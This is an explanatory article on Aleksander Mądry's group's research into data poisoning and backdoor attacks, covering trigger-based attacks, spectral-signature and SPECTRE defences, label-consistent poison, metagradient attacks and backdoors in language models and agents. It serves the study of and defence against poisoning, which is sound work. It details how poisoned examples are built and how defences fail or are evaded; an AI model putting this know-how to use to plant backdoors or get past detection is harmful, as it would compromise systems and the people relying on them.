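# Aleksander Mądry's research on backdoor attacks and data poisoning

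## Data poisoning and backdoor attacks: the problem Mądry's group took up

Data poisoning is an attack in which an adversary adds or alters training examples so that a machine learning model trained on them misbehaves. A backdoor attack is a kind of data poisoning whose effect stays hidden until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Poisoning goes back at least to the statistical spam filters of the 2000s. Backdoors in deep neural networks date from 2017, and Aleksander Mądry, a professor of computer science at MIT, began publishing on them with his students and collaborators in 2018. Their first paper on the subject proposed a way to find poisoned examples. The group later built an attack whose poisoned images carry correct labels (2019), argued that without further assumptions a trigger is indistinguishable from any other feature of the data (2023), and computed harmful training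 data directly (2025).

### Learning from other people's labels

A classifier is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, that takes an input x (an image, say) and returns one label from a fixed set. It learns from n examples, each an input x_i with a label y_i. Training searches for the parameters that make the average loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{\ell_\theta(x_1, y_1) + \ell_\theta(x_2, y_2) + \dots + \ell_\theta(x_n, y_n)}{n}$$

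The loss ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model gives the stated label a lower probability. Each step of the search takes a random handful of examples, works out which change to the parameters would lower the loss on them, and makes a little of that change. The search repeats this step many times. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that examples the model gets wrong weigh more in each step than examples it already gets right, so a few hard ones can have an outsized influence on the result.

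The formula does not check whether labels are correct. If a photograph of a plane is labelled "bird", training will push the parameters towards classifying it as a bird, as far as the other examples allow.

Large training sets come from the open web, and nobody looks through all the examples, as somebody could with a few thousand images. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) contrast this with ordinary computer security, which keeps strangers out with firewalls and passwords, whereas "dataset creators often invite the outside world in". An attacker can put corrupted material online and wait for a scraper to collect it, or send it directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, puts the price of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M,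 a web-scale image dataset, at about $60. Training on unchecked data persists because it does little harm when nobody is trying to exploit it. Turner and colleagues note that accidental bad examples tend to worsen a model only slightly.

### What an attacker can aim for

Surveys such as *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sort the attacks by goal. Some kinds are much easier for a victim to notice than others.

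The oldest goal of data poisoning is to make a model less accurate overall. An attacker could target SpamBayes, an early spam filter, by sending spam filled with words from legitimate mail. Once the filter had learned from those messages, it gave legitimate mail a higher spam score. Attacks like this work best on simple models. Turner and colleagues point out that a large neural network can memorise the outliers and keep its accuracy on everything else. When an attack does reduce accuracy, the drop shows up in the first routine test.

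An attacker may instead want a wrong answer only on particular inputs. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of Venomave, an attack on speech recognition that changes how the system recognizes a particular digit spoken by a particular person. Such an attack hardly changes overall accuracy, but the attacker has to know the target before training starts and gains nothing on any other input.

A backdoor removes that restriction. The attacker teaches the model to respond to a trigger and can then add the trigger to any input. The attack requires a second point of access, because someone has to put the trigger in front of the deployed model, for instance by placing a sticker on a road sign.

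### BadNets, and the same attack on CIFAR-10

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack that Mądry's group at MIT built on. Its experiments used handwritten digits and road signs. Mądry's group applied the attack to CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, such as planes, cars, birds and cats, with 5,000 training images per class and 10,000 test images in total.

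Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify planes as birds, so "bird" is the target label. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) took photographs of planes, turned one pixel near the bottom right grey, relabelled the pictures "bird" and added them to the training set. The grey pixel could pass for part of a cloud. The user then trains the network normally. When the attacker later greys the same pixel in a new photograph of a plane, the network classifies it as a bird. As few as 250 poisoned pictures were enough for attacks of this kind, which is 5% of one class and about 0.5% of the training set.

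The network learns to use the pixel because it is the only feature that the 250 doctored planes share and the 5,000 unaltered ones lack. The two groups otherwise look alike, and the unaltered pictures train the network to answer "plane", so the loss on the doctored ones stays high until the network finds a way to tell them apart. A single pixel in a fixed place is also much easier to learn than the shape of a bird.

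To measure the result, Turner and colleagues write T(x) for the input x with the trigger applied, and define the attack success rate as

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\middle|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

The attack success rate is the share of test images from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger. Tran and colleagues used a narrower version, with 1,000 test images from the one class under attack, and found that the networks gave close to 90% of them the target label. On ordinary test images the same networks scored 92–93%, the same as a network trained on clean data.

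That last figure makes backdoors a distinct problem. Test accuracy estimates how often f(x) is right for x drawn from ordinary data. The attack success rate concerns T(x), and an ordinary test set contains almost no such inputs, so a model can have both a perfect backdoor and a perfect test score. A bigger test set of the same kind would not help. The original BadNets experiments showed how little a backdoor can affect ordinary accuracy. On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues tried all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit, and the error rate on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points; in some cases it fell. On American road signs, a clean detector averaged 90.0% and three backdoored ones between 87.1% and 90.2%, while the backdoored ones classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed limit signs. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign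 near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

The method's weak point is its incorrect labels, which is why researchers call it a dirty-label attack. Someone looking through the bird pictures would find 250 planes among them.

### Who controls what

In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues considered a user who sends a training job to a cloud provider or downloads a finished model, so their attacker ran the training and could change anything about it. For some of the digit attacks, they had to adjust the step size and batch size before training would converge. Within the year, according to Goldblum and colleagues, other researchers showed that the attack also works without access to training and with far fewer poisoned examples, which means a poisoned dataset can threaten organisations that train their own models.

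In the threat model of the MIT papers, the attacker can place a limited number of examples in the training set, and the user does the training. The attacker wants the network to behave normally on clean inputs and to predict the target label on triggered ones. The attacker knows the network's architecture and training procedure and has access to similar data. Turner and colleagues defend these generous assumptions by arguing that most developers use the same few architectures and methods, and that public datasets exist for most tasks. They also test a weaker attacker who has only a different dataset and attacks a different architecture.

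This arrangement gives a defender more options than the one in *BadNets*, because the user has both the dataset and the trained network, can examine them, and can retrain after removing examples.

### Mądry, and the survey he co-wrote

Mądry worked on adversarial examples before he turned to backdoors. Adversarial examples are inputs changed slightly so that a model makes mistakes on them, even if it was trained on clean data. His best-known work on them is a method for training networks to withstand changes up to a given size r. This method only partly protects against backdoors. Tran and colleagues observe that a network with this protection would also resist any trigger smaller than r, but a trigger that sets one pixel to an arbitrary colour is far larger than the values of r for which the training works.

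In 2023 he joined OpenAI and set up its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported that the company moved him to a job on AI reasoning in July 2024. He resigned in May 2026 and returned that October to work with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026).

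*Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, whose nine authors from four universities include Mądry, is the group's closest thing to an overview of the subject. It classifies attacks mainly by the access they require. Training-only attacks need no access to the model after deployment, and they can either damage its performance generally or cause errors on chosen inputs. Backdoor attacks need access both during training and after deployment. The survey separates backdoor attacks that work on whatever model the victim trains, such as the one described above, from those tailored to a particular network. It divides defences into those that detect tampering, either in the training examples or in the finished model, and those that try to produce a sound model despite it.

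The survey also acknowledges that the evidence was uneven in 2020. Experimental settings varied so much that many attacks had never been compared under the same conditions. In one benchmark, many of the training-only methods were less effective than claimed when the victim changed the architecture, optimiser or data augmentation.

### The same threat in language models

All of this concerned image classifiers a few years ago. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read, most of it from the public web, and for a while the sheer volume looked like a protection: if an attacker has to control a fixed percentage of the data, a larger dataset calls for more poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption in a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan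 Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. A set of 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor at every size, and 100 documents did not. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training text. (That Tran and colleagues also needed 250 examples is an accident.)

The backdoor in that study only made the model produce gibberish, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also left out post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant, and they saw backdoors fade somewhat when training continued on clean text. There was reason to expect this, since the 2020 survey reported that retraining an entire image model on clean data nearly eliminated a basic backdoor.

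A year later that hope looks weaker. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, and the backdoors survived a clean post-training process that turned each model into an agent able to run commands on a computer. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, which is a lot of text, the more effective of two kinds of trigger made the agent issue the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of test prompts at the smallest size, 51.9% at the middle one and 92.7% at the largest. With the other kind, the largest model reached 10.5%. A poisoned share of 0.0005% is about 500,000 tokens (word fragments), close to the 420,000 in the earlier study's 250 documents. For that share, Hu and colleagues report only that the attack's success rate on the largest model stayed above zero, so the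 two studies together do not show that 250 documents can take over an agent.

Not every kind of poisoning gets worse as models get larger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports on text planted in public online discussions to make models favour one entity over another, without a trigger. Models of 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect after instruction tuning (training on examples of how to follow requests), while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The lack of a trigger may explain the difference, because ordinary training examples can correct a bias that appears in ordinary answers, but not a response to a pattern that never occurs in those examples. Neither study tests this directly.

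As for general damage, the oldest of the aims, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a language model predicts clean text as the poisoned share ε of its training data grows. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts, follows roughly

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where a is not a whole number, and both C and a rose with model size in their runs. The poisoned shares here were larger than in the backdoor studies, since the point was to degrade the model as a whole.

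Anthropic argues that getting particular material into a particular company's training set is harder for an attacker than producing enough documents, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer. It also considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model.

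## 2018: finding poisoned examples through spectral signatures

A defender who inspects a suspect training set does not know whether the trigger is a grey pixel, a sticker or something else, so they cannot search for it directly. Tran and colleagues instead examined the internal activations that the training images produced in a network trained on them. If 250 pictures labelled "bird" share a pixel that decides their label, training gives that pixel a large influence on these activations. The pictures that contain it should then stand out in the activations, even if they look ordinary to a person. The researchers call the resulting trace a spectral signature, after the spectrum of a matrix, which consists of the numbers that measure how much a set of vectors varies in each of its main directions.

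### What training does to the trigger

A network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns it into a new list of numbers. Early layers mostly respond to edges, while later ones respond to whatever helps tell the classes apart. The list from a chosen late layer is the image's learned representation, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Tran and colleagues compared 5,000 correctly labelled images with 500 poisoned ones that had the same label, both as raw pixels and as representations. No measurement they tried on the raw pixels separated the two groups. Photographs of birds vary so much in background, pose and lighting that one altered pixel doesn't stand out. The representations of the poisoned images tended to have unusual lengths (distances from the origin), but the two groups overlapped a lot. They separated clearly only along the direction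 in which the representations vary most. The researchers also tried the whole method on raw images, and it failed even with random flips and shifts switched off so that the trigger stayed in one place.

### The algorithm

The procedure needs only the suspect data, a network and a guess at how much poison there might be.

1. Train the network on the whole dataset, poison included.
2. Take one class at a time and record the representation R(x_i) of each of its n training images. The main experiments used a ResNet, a standard image network, and read the representations near its end, at the second-to-last block of layers.
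3. Compute the average representation R̂ of the class and subtract it from each R(x_i).
4. Stack the results into a matrix with one row per image, and find its top right singular vector v. This is the direction along which the rows vary most.
5. Give each image an outlier score, the square of its position along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

6. Remove the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the assumed amount of poison, ε.
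7. Once every class has gone through this, train a new network from scratch on what remains.

The defender does not know which class the attacker has chosen, so the algorithm removes images from all of them. If the defender assumes 250 images are poisoned, the algorithm removes 375 from each class. On CIFAR-10, that is 3,750 of about 50,000 images, and at least 3,500 of those removed are clean. Even so, accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 92–93%.

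### Why the top direction finds the poison

Call the clean representations in a class D and the poisoned ones W, with means μ_D and μ_W, and let Δ be the difference between the means. The class that the defender sees is a mixture of the two, with a share ε of poison. Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the top direction separates the groups if ε is below one half and

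$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \;\geq\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Clean and poisoned examples count as separated here if, for some cutoff along v, less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples fall short of it.

The proof rests on the covariance matrix, which gives the variance of a set of points in every direction. Along a direction u (a vector of length one), the variance of the whole class is

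$$\mathrm{Var}_u(\text{class}) = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,(u\cdot\Delta)^2 + (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(D) + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Var}_u(W)$$

The first term comes from the gap between the means, which adds ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ to the covariance matrix. It is greatest when u points along Δ and zero when u is at right angles to Δ. The other two terms together never exceed σ². With 5% poison and the smallest gap that the condition allows, the extra variance along Δ is 0.05 × 0.95 × 120σ², or 5.7σ². No direction at right angles to Δ can match that, so the direction of greatest variance must lean towards Δ. At this share of poison, by the bound in the proof, v is within about 25 degrees of Δ.

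The required distance is σ times the square root of 6/ε. That is about 8σ when poison makes up 10% of the class, 11σ at 5% and 24σ at 1%. Rarer poison is harder to find because a few points add little to the variance of a large class, so they must lie further away to have the same effect on v. The cutoff must also be stricter, because when 1% of the class is poisoned, wrongly flagging 1% of the clean images produces about as many false alarms as there are poisoned images.

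The lemma explains why the method works, but the measurements suggest that the method also works at distances much smaller than the lemma requires. The lemma relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and is therefore loose for most of them, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constants. When they added poisoned planes to the birds, the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The second was now 1,207, so the birds' own leading direction seems to have dropped to second place. Poisoned cars among the cats raised the largest value from 1,017 to 1,884. Assuming 500 poisoned images, as in the plots, the reported shifts in the class averages put the planes roughly 4σ from the birds and the cars between 5σ and 6σ from the cats, while the lemma requires about 8σ.

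### Results on CIFAR-10

The experiments covered eight pairs of classes, half of them picked by hand and half at random, with triggers in the form of a pixel, an X or an L. The attacker added poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of the target class, which is 250 or 500. A selection of the results:

| Target class | Poisoned images | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Same test on a clean network |
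|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Cat (a different attack) | 250 | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |

The last column is needed because a clean network also makes mistakes. Without that column, 8.3% would look like a surviving backdoor. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the sixteen runs in the main results, and in all sixteen the attack success rate ended within one percentage point of the clean network's. The gap was slightly larger in an additional run in the appendix, where the rate ended at 2.6%, compared with 1.1% for the clean network.

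The method did worst against the attack on birds with 250 poisoned images, where it missed 57, too few to restore the backdoor. Across the runs with 250 poisoned images, it missed more when the attack had been less successful: 57 images at 74% success, 24 at 83%, 10 at 89% and none at 98% or above. This would be expected if the network creates the signature by learning the trigger, since a network that has only partly learned the trigger has not amplified it much.

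Tran and colleagues contradict themselves on how much poison an attack needs. Early in their paper, they claim that 250 images, or 5%, are enough. Later they say that 5% was too little to fool the network about 90% of the time in their two example attacks, which put a grey pixel on planes and a brown one on cars. Their table gives success rates of 74.2% and 83.3% for these attacks. Other triggers reached 98% or more with 250 images, so the amount needed depends on the trigger.

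### The reviewers' objections

Tran and colleagues' paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. Two of the four reviewers worried about classes that contain several kinds of thing. In a class called "mammals", for example, the algorithm might mistake the bears, dogs or cats for the poison. Both reviewers also wanted tests on more than one network architecture, and one objected to the use of a single dataset. Both pointed out that nobody had tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it and tries to get past it.

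The published version tests mixed classes by merging cats and dogs into a class called "pets". By the covariance formula, an even split between two kinds adds a quarter of ΔΔᵀ, where Δ is now the gap between cats and dogs. Poison at 5% gets a weight of only 0.0475, about a fifth as much. Other things being equal, it therefore has to lie more than twice as far from the clean average as cats lie from dogs before its direction becomes the dominant one. The poison evidently lay that far away, since the method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs where the attacker labelled cars as pets. In the runs where pets were labelled as cars, at most six poisoned images remained, and attack success fell to 0.25% or less.

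One reviewer still placed the paper "just below the threshold" after reading the researchers' reply, partly because the researchers had not tested unusual but harmless images. The pets experiment does not settle this concern, because cats and dogs are similar animals and appeared in equal numbers. A small, distinctive group of clean images would produce the same kind of signature as poison, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two. The appendix repeats the attacks on a VGG, an older type of image network, with similar results. Those runs all used 500 poisoned images, because 250 often failed to install a backdoor. All the experiments used the CIFAR-10 dataset.

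### Where the method fails, and a repair

In *SPECTRE* (2021), Hayase, Kong and colleagues repeated the one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 with a matching network and varied the number of poisoned images, which were trucks labelled as deer.

| Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Poison removed by the 2018 method | Attack success after the 2018 method | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
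| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 51.9% | 0.0% |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 2.3% | 0.0% |

With roughly 64 to 256 poisoned images, the attack works despite the 2018 defence. With 125, the defence discarded nearly 190 pictures of deer, all clean, and the retrained network was more vulnerable than the original. Some of that increase may be chance variation between training runs, because with 31 poisoned images the attack's success rate fell after retraining even though the defence had again removed no poisoned images.

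Large amounts of poison were sometimes hard to find too. Hayase and colleagues tried nine other pairs of classes with 500 poisoned images each, and the 2018 method brought attack success below 5% in only three of them. When the attacker labelled deer as cars, the method removed 283 of the 500 images and the attack still worked 99.4% of the time. In the original paper's main experiments with 500 poisoned images, by contrast, at most seven survived. The original attacks also used larger triggers such as an X or an L, which may account for some of the difference.

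Hayase and colleagues trace the failure to the uneven spread of clean representations. The lemma's σ² is an upper limit on the variance in every direction, so the most variable direction determines it, but the poison may lie along a direction in which clean images hardly vary. Suppose clean images have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in a second, and 2.5% of the class is poison, displaced by 20 units in the second direction. The displacement adds 0.025 × 0.975 × 400, or about 10, to the variance there, bringing it to about 11. That is far below 100, so the top direction is still the first one, and the poisoned images get unremarkable scores even though they are 20 standard deviations from the clean average in the second.

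The remedy is to rescale the data so that clean images vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening. In the example, both directions would then have a clean variance of 1, and the poisoned direction would stand out with a variance of 11. But the defender has no clean data from which to measure the variances. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class would fail because the poison has inflated that covariance, so every direction, including the poisoned one, would end up with a variance of exactly 1.

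SPECTRE therefore uses robust covariance estimation, which estimates the covariance of the clean data even when some points are corrupted. The estimator starts with the ordinary covariance and looks for any quadratic function of the data that varies more than it would under a Gaussian distribution with that covariance. It removes the points responsible and repeats this until it finds no such function. Reliable estimation takes far more examples than there are dimensions, but each class has only 5,000 images with 4,096-dimensional representations, so SPECTRE first reduces the representations to a much smaller number of directions, which it chooses separately for each dataset.

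After whitening, each image has a vector h̃_i, and the algorithm scores it with

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^{\top} Q\, \tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right)$$

where Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened data, I is the identity matrix and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. If α is zero, the score is the average squared length over all directions. As α grows, it approaches the squared projection onto the top direction alone, as in the 2018 method. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, because the single direction missed strong signatures spread over several directions and the plain length missed weak ones. The estimation step matters most when poison is scarce. With 125 poisoned images, the algorithm removed none of them without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with the robust version.

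Hayase and colleagues say in their abstract that SPECTRE completely removes backdoors whenever the benchmark attacks succeed, but their appendix contains exceptions. In a harder version of the pixel attack, with dogs labelled as cats, SPECTRE removed one of 125 poisoned images and the attack succeeded 66.8% of the time. They suspect that in such cases the network merges the clean and poisoned images before the layer that the defence examines. SPECTRE's advantage over the 2018 method also did not hold in every setting. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues found that the older method did better in all six attacks on which they ran both.

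### Too much poison, and poison in code

The method can fail when poison is common as well as when it is rare. In a small experiment reported in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) poisoned 10% of all CIFAR-10 training images and gave them a single label, so that half of the target class was poison. The attack succeeded 97.2% of the time. The spectral score ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one with a probability of 0.545, where guessing gives 0.5. Tamang does not explain this result, but a possible reason is that the algorithm measures distance from the class average. That average lies ε‖Δ‖ from the centre of the clean group and (1−ε)‖Δ‖ from the centre of the poisoned one. When ε is one half, these distances are equal, so even perfectly separated groups would get similar scores. The lemma also stops applying at this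 point.

Researchers have since applied the method to models that read and write program code, usually with the top ten directions instead of one. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 28 settings against nine attacks on a model that summarises code. When 1% of the data was poisoned, attacks succeeded 97.8% of the time on average under settings with one to three directions, and 10.8% of the time under settings with ten or more. This agrees with Hayase and colleagues' diagnosis that rare poison lies outside the leading direction. At 5% and 10% poisoning, the number of directions made little difference, and average success stayed above 75%. For some of these attacks, another setting worked much better. One attack at 5% succeeded every time under the usual setting but 4.3% of the time under the best one. However, Le and colleagues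 identified the best settings by running the attacks, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do.

The method also depends on the presence of a trigger. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, replaced secure code in a training set with working but vulnerable versions and left the task descriptions unchanged. In the best case, with a fifth of the data poisoned, spectral signatures found a quarter of the poisoned examples, and half of the examples they flagged were clean. Semgrep, an ordinary program that scans code for known weaknesses, found 62% of the poisoned examples, and 20% of the examples it flagged were clean. The dataset had well under 2,000 examples, but the result fits the original reasoning that the network has nothing to amplify without a shared pattern that decides the output.

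These tests do not resolve the reviewers' question about an attacker who knows the defence. Khaddaj and colleagues report that such an attacker can succeed by removing the separation between clean and poisoned representations. Both the 2018 method and SPECTRE depend on that separation.

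## 2019 and 2025: designing poisoned training examples

The defences described so far examine a network's activations, but people can also detect a dirty-label attack by looking at the training images. Turner and colleagues tested how many images a person would need to inspect. They trained an ordinary classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by loss, which tends to be high for mislabelled images. The top 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, while a random 300 would include fewer than one on average. The rest of the top 300 were clean images that also had high loss.

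The researchers therefore set out to build a label-consistent attack, a backdoor attack whose poisoned examples look correctly labelled to a person. Others had already built attacks with correct labels, often called "clean-label" attacks, but these aimed only to change a model's answer on particular test inputs.

### Why correct labels defeat the simple attack

The obvious first attempt, adding the trigger to photographs of birds and keeping the label "bird", hardly works. Even with the trigger on 25% of a class, or 1,250 images, attack success exceeded 50% for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. When the poisoned images were mislabeled, 75 were enough for a very effective attack.

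The difference comes from the loss. A network that recognises a bird by its shape already has a low loss on that picture, and learning the trigger would barely lower it. When a picture of a plane is labelled "bird", the network can lower its loss only by learning the trigger. Turner and colleagues concluded that the poisoned images have to be hard for the network to classify by their content, so that it relies on the trigger, but still look like birds to a person.

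The researchers made images harder to classify in two ways. One uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. Similar lists give similar pictures, so a list partway between those for a bird and a frog gives a picture that looks partly like both. They moved each image's list a fifth of the way towards the list for an image from the wrong class.

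The other way uses adversarial perturbations, the small changes that turn an image into an adversarial example. For an image x with its true label y, the attacker looks for the nearby image with the highest loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x'-x\|\,\le\, r}{\arg\max}\; \ell_\theta(x', y)$$

The parameters θ belong to a separate network that the attacker trained beforehand, since the victim's network does not exist yet. This works because changes that make one network misclassify an input often make others misclassify it too. The attacker then adds the trigger and keeps the true label.

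Raising the size limit r allowed larger changes, which made the attack stronger but the labels less believable. Turner and colleagues chose a limit of 300, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to an image's 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 255. Spread evenly, that is a change of about 5 per value. By their own judgement, every image they inspected at this limit still matched its label.

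### Results

With adversarial perturbations, 75 poisoned images (1.5% of a class) gave an attack success rate above 50% for half the classes. Accuracy on clean test images did not change, except when every image in the target class carried the trigger. In that case, the network learned to recognise the class by the trigger alone and misclassified the entire class when the trigger was absent.

These runs used conditions that favoured the attacker. The trigger was a plainly visible black-and-white pattern in one corner, and training did not include data augmentation, the common practice of randomly flipping and cropping images. With augmentation, the pattern moved or fell outside the crop, and the attack became almost useless. Turner and colleagues then put the pattern in all four corners, mirrored so that a flip left it unchanged. With this trigger, augmentation made the attack more successful.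 They suspect that the flipped and cropped images are harder to learn, which makes the network rely more on the trigger.

They also made the trigger fainter by shifting its pixels by 16 levels instead of turning them black or white. With the faint trigger and augmentation, the attack needed about 300 poisoned images, or 6% of a class and 0.6% of the training set. An attacker may not need to hide the trigger once the model is in use, so they also tested the network on the full-strength pattern. This raised success to nearly 100% in every case where the faint trigger had worked more than 20% of the time.

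The weaker attacker, who works from a different dataset and architecture, did worse but still far better than the simple correct-label attack. The researchers also repeated the inspection test on their own attack and found no clearly mislabelled images among the 20 poisoned images that the screening classifier ranked highest. This shows only that the attack can get past a person, since defences that examine activations do not depend on a label looking wrong.

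### Evidence for the mechanism

If the network relies on the trigger, it should fail on the poisoned training images once the trigger is removed. Turner and colleagues checked this throughout training. The loss on poisoned images with the trigger was as low as on clean images, and often lower, but it stayed high to the end of training when the trigger was removed. The network had trained on those same pictures with correct labels, so it could have learned their content, but the high loss indicates that it learned the trigger instead.

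Making pictures harder to classify does not always strengthen the attack, however. When the researchers added random noise to pictures of dogs before applying the trigger, a little noise made the attack more effective and a lot made it less so. Their explanation is that a very noisy picture contains nothing that conflicts with the trigger, so the network can learn to follow the trigger in such pictures and still ignore it in a clear photograph of a truck. Adversarial perturbations add features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn to answer "dog" in spite of them. This is much closer to what the attacker needs later, when the trigger has to override the features of a truck. It would also explain why perturbations worked better than the GAN's pictures, which tend to be blurry. The noise experiment fits this explanation but covers only one class.

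### An independent re-test

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues rebuilt several attacks and changed the conditions one at a time. They ran each test 100 times with randomly chosen classes and images, and counted how often the attack changed the model's answer on a chosen image. For the label-consistent attack, they used 500 poisoned images and a small patch in the lower right corner.

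| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2019 attack | 86% |
| Victim trains a ResNet-18, a more widely used network | 80% |
| Image changes limited to 8 levels per colour value instead of 16 | 10% |
| Data normalisation and augmentation | 1% |
| Standard benchmark, average of three networks | 1% |

The attack works, but it is fragile in this form. The 1% result under augmentation agrees with the 2019 experiments, in which a one-corner trigger also failed. The re-test did not use the four-corner version, which Turner and colleagues had designed to survive augmentation, so the result is not evidence against that version.

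The drop to 10% is harder to interpret because the limit covers the patch as well as the perturbation. A patch that shifts pixels by at most 8 levels is half as strong as the faintest trigger in the 2019 paper. Moving every value in an image by 8 levels changes it by 443 on the scale where Turner and colleagues allowed 300, so the limit still allowed large enough perturbations to make the images hard to classify. The weaker patch may therefore be the main cause of the drop. Most attacks did poorly on the standard benchmark, which combines the 8-level limit with augmentation. The best of the six, which targets a single image and uses no trigger, succeeded 26% of the time.

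Schwarzschild and colleagues also asked whether an attacker could get enough images into a dataset. This matters especially for label-consistent attacks, because all the poisoned images have to come from the target class. They searched Google Images for each of the ten class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source for each class supplied between 5 and 14 images. They took this as a sign that attackers would struggle to poison much of a scraped dataset. But the 2019 attack needed only 6% of a class, and for most of the ten classes the largest source supplied more than 6% of the results.

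### Metagradients: tracing the effect of data through training

The 2019 attack started from an idea about what networks learn easily. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), with Mądry as last author, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues instead calculated which changes to the training data would do the most damage. They tried to make a network less accurate overall rather than plant a backdoor. Such attacks had mostly worked on simple models, and according to Engstrom and colleagues, reducing a deep network's accuracy by more than the share of data the attacker controlled was still difficult in 2025.

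An ordinary gradient gives the change in the loss for a small change in each of the model's parameters, and training uses it to adjust them. A metagradient does the same for choices made before training. Let z stand for those choices, A(z) for the model that training produces from them, and φ for a measure of that model's performance, such as its loss on a set of validation images. The metagradient is

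$$\nabla_z\, \phi(A(z))$$

If z consists of the pixels of some training images, the metagradient has one number for each colour value of each pixel, giving the rate at which the trained model's loss would change if that value changed slightly. Most of the paper's applications use these numbers to improve the data, but an attacker can use them to change the data so that the loss rises.

Calculating a metagradient means working backwards through the whole of training. Each step turns the current state s_t (the parameters and whatever else the training algorithm keeps track of) into the next one, s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z). By the chain rule, the metagradient is a sum over all T steps:

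$$\nabla_z\, \phi(A(z)) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial \phi(s_T)}{\partial s_t}\cdot\frac{\partial h_{t-1}(s_{t-1}, z)}{\partial z}$$

The first factor is the effect of one step on the final result, and the second is the direct effect of the choices on that step. Computing the sum requires every intermediate state in reverse order, and storing them all takes too much memory for a large model. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves only a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of training, which works if training is exactly repeatable. For 1,000 steps, roughly 30 saved states and four runs of training could be enough. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the computation required as comparable to that of training, but Engstrom and colleagues describe it as considerably greater, since each backward step takes two to three times the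 usual work.

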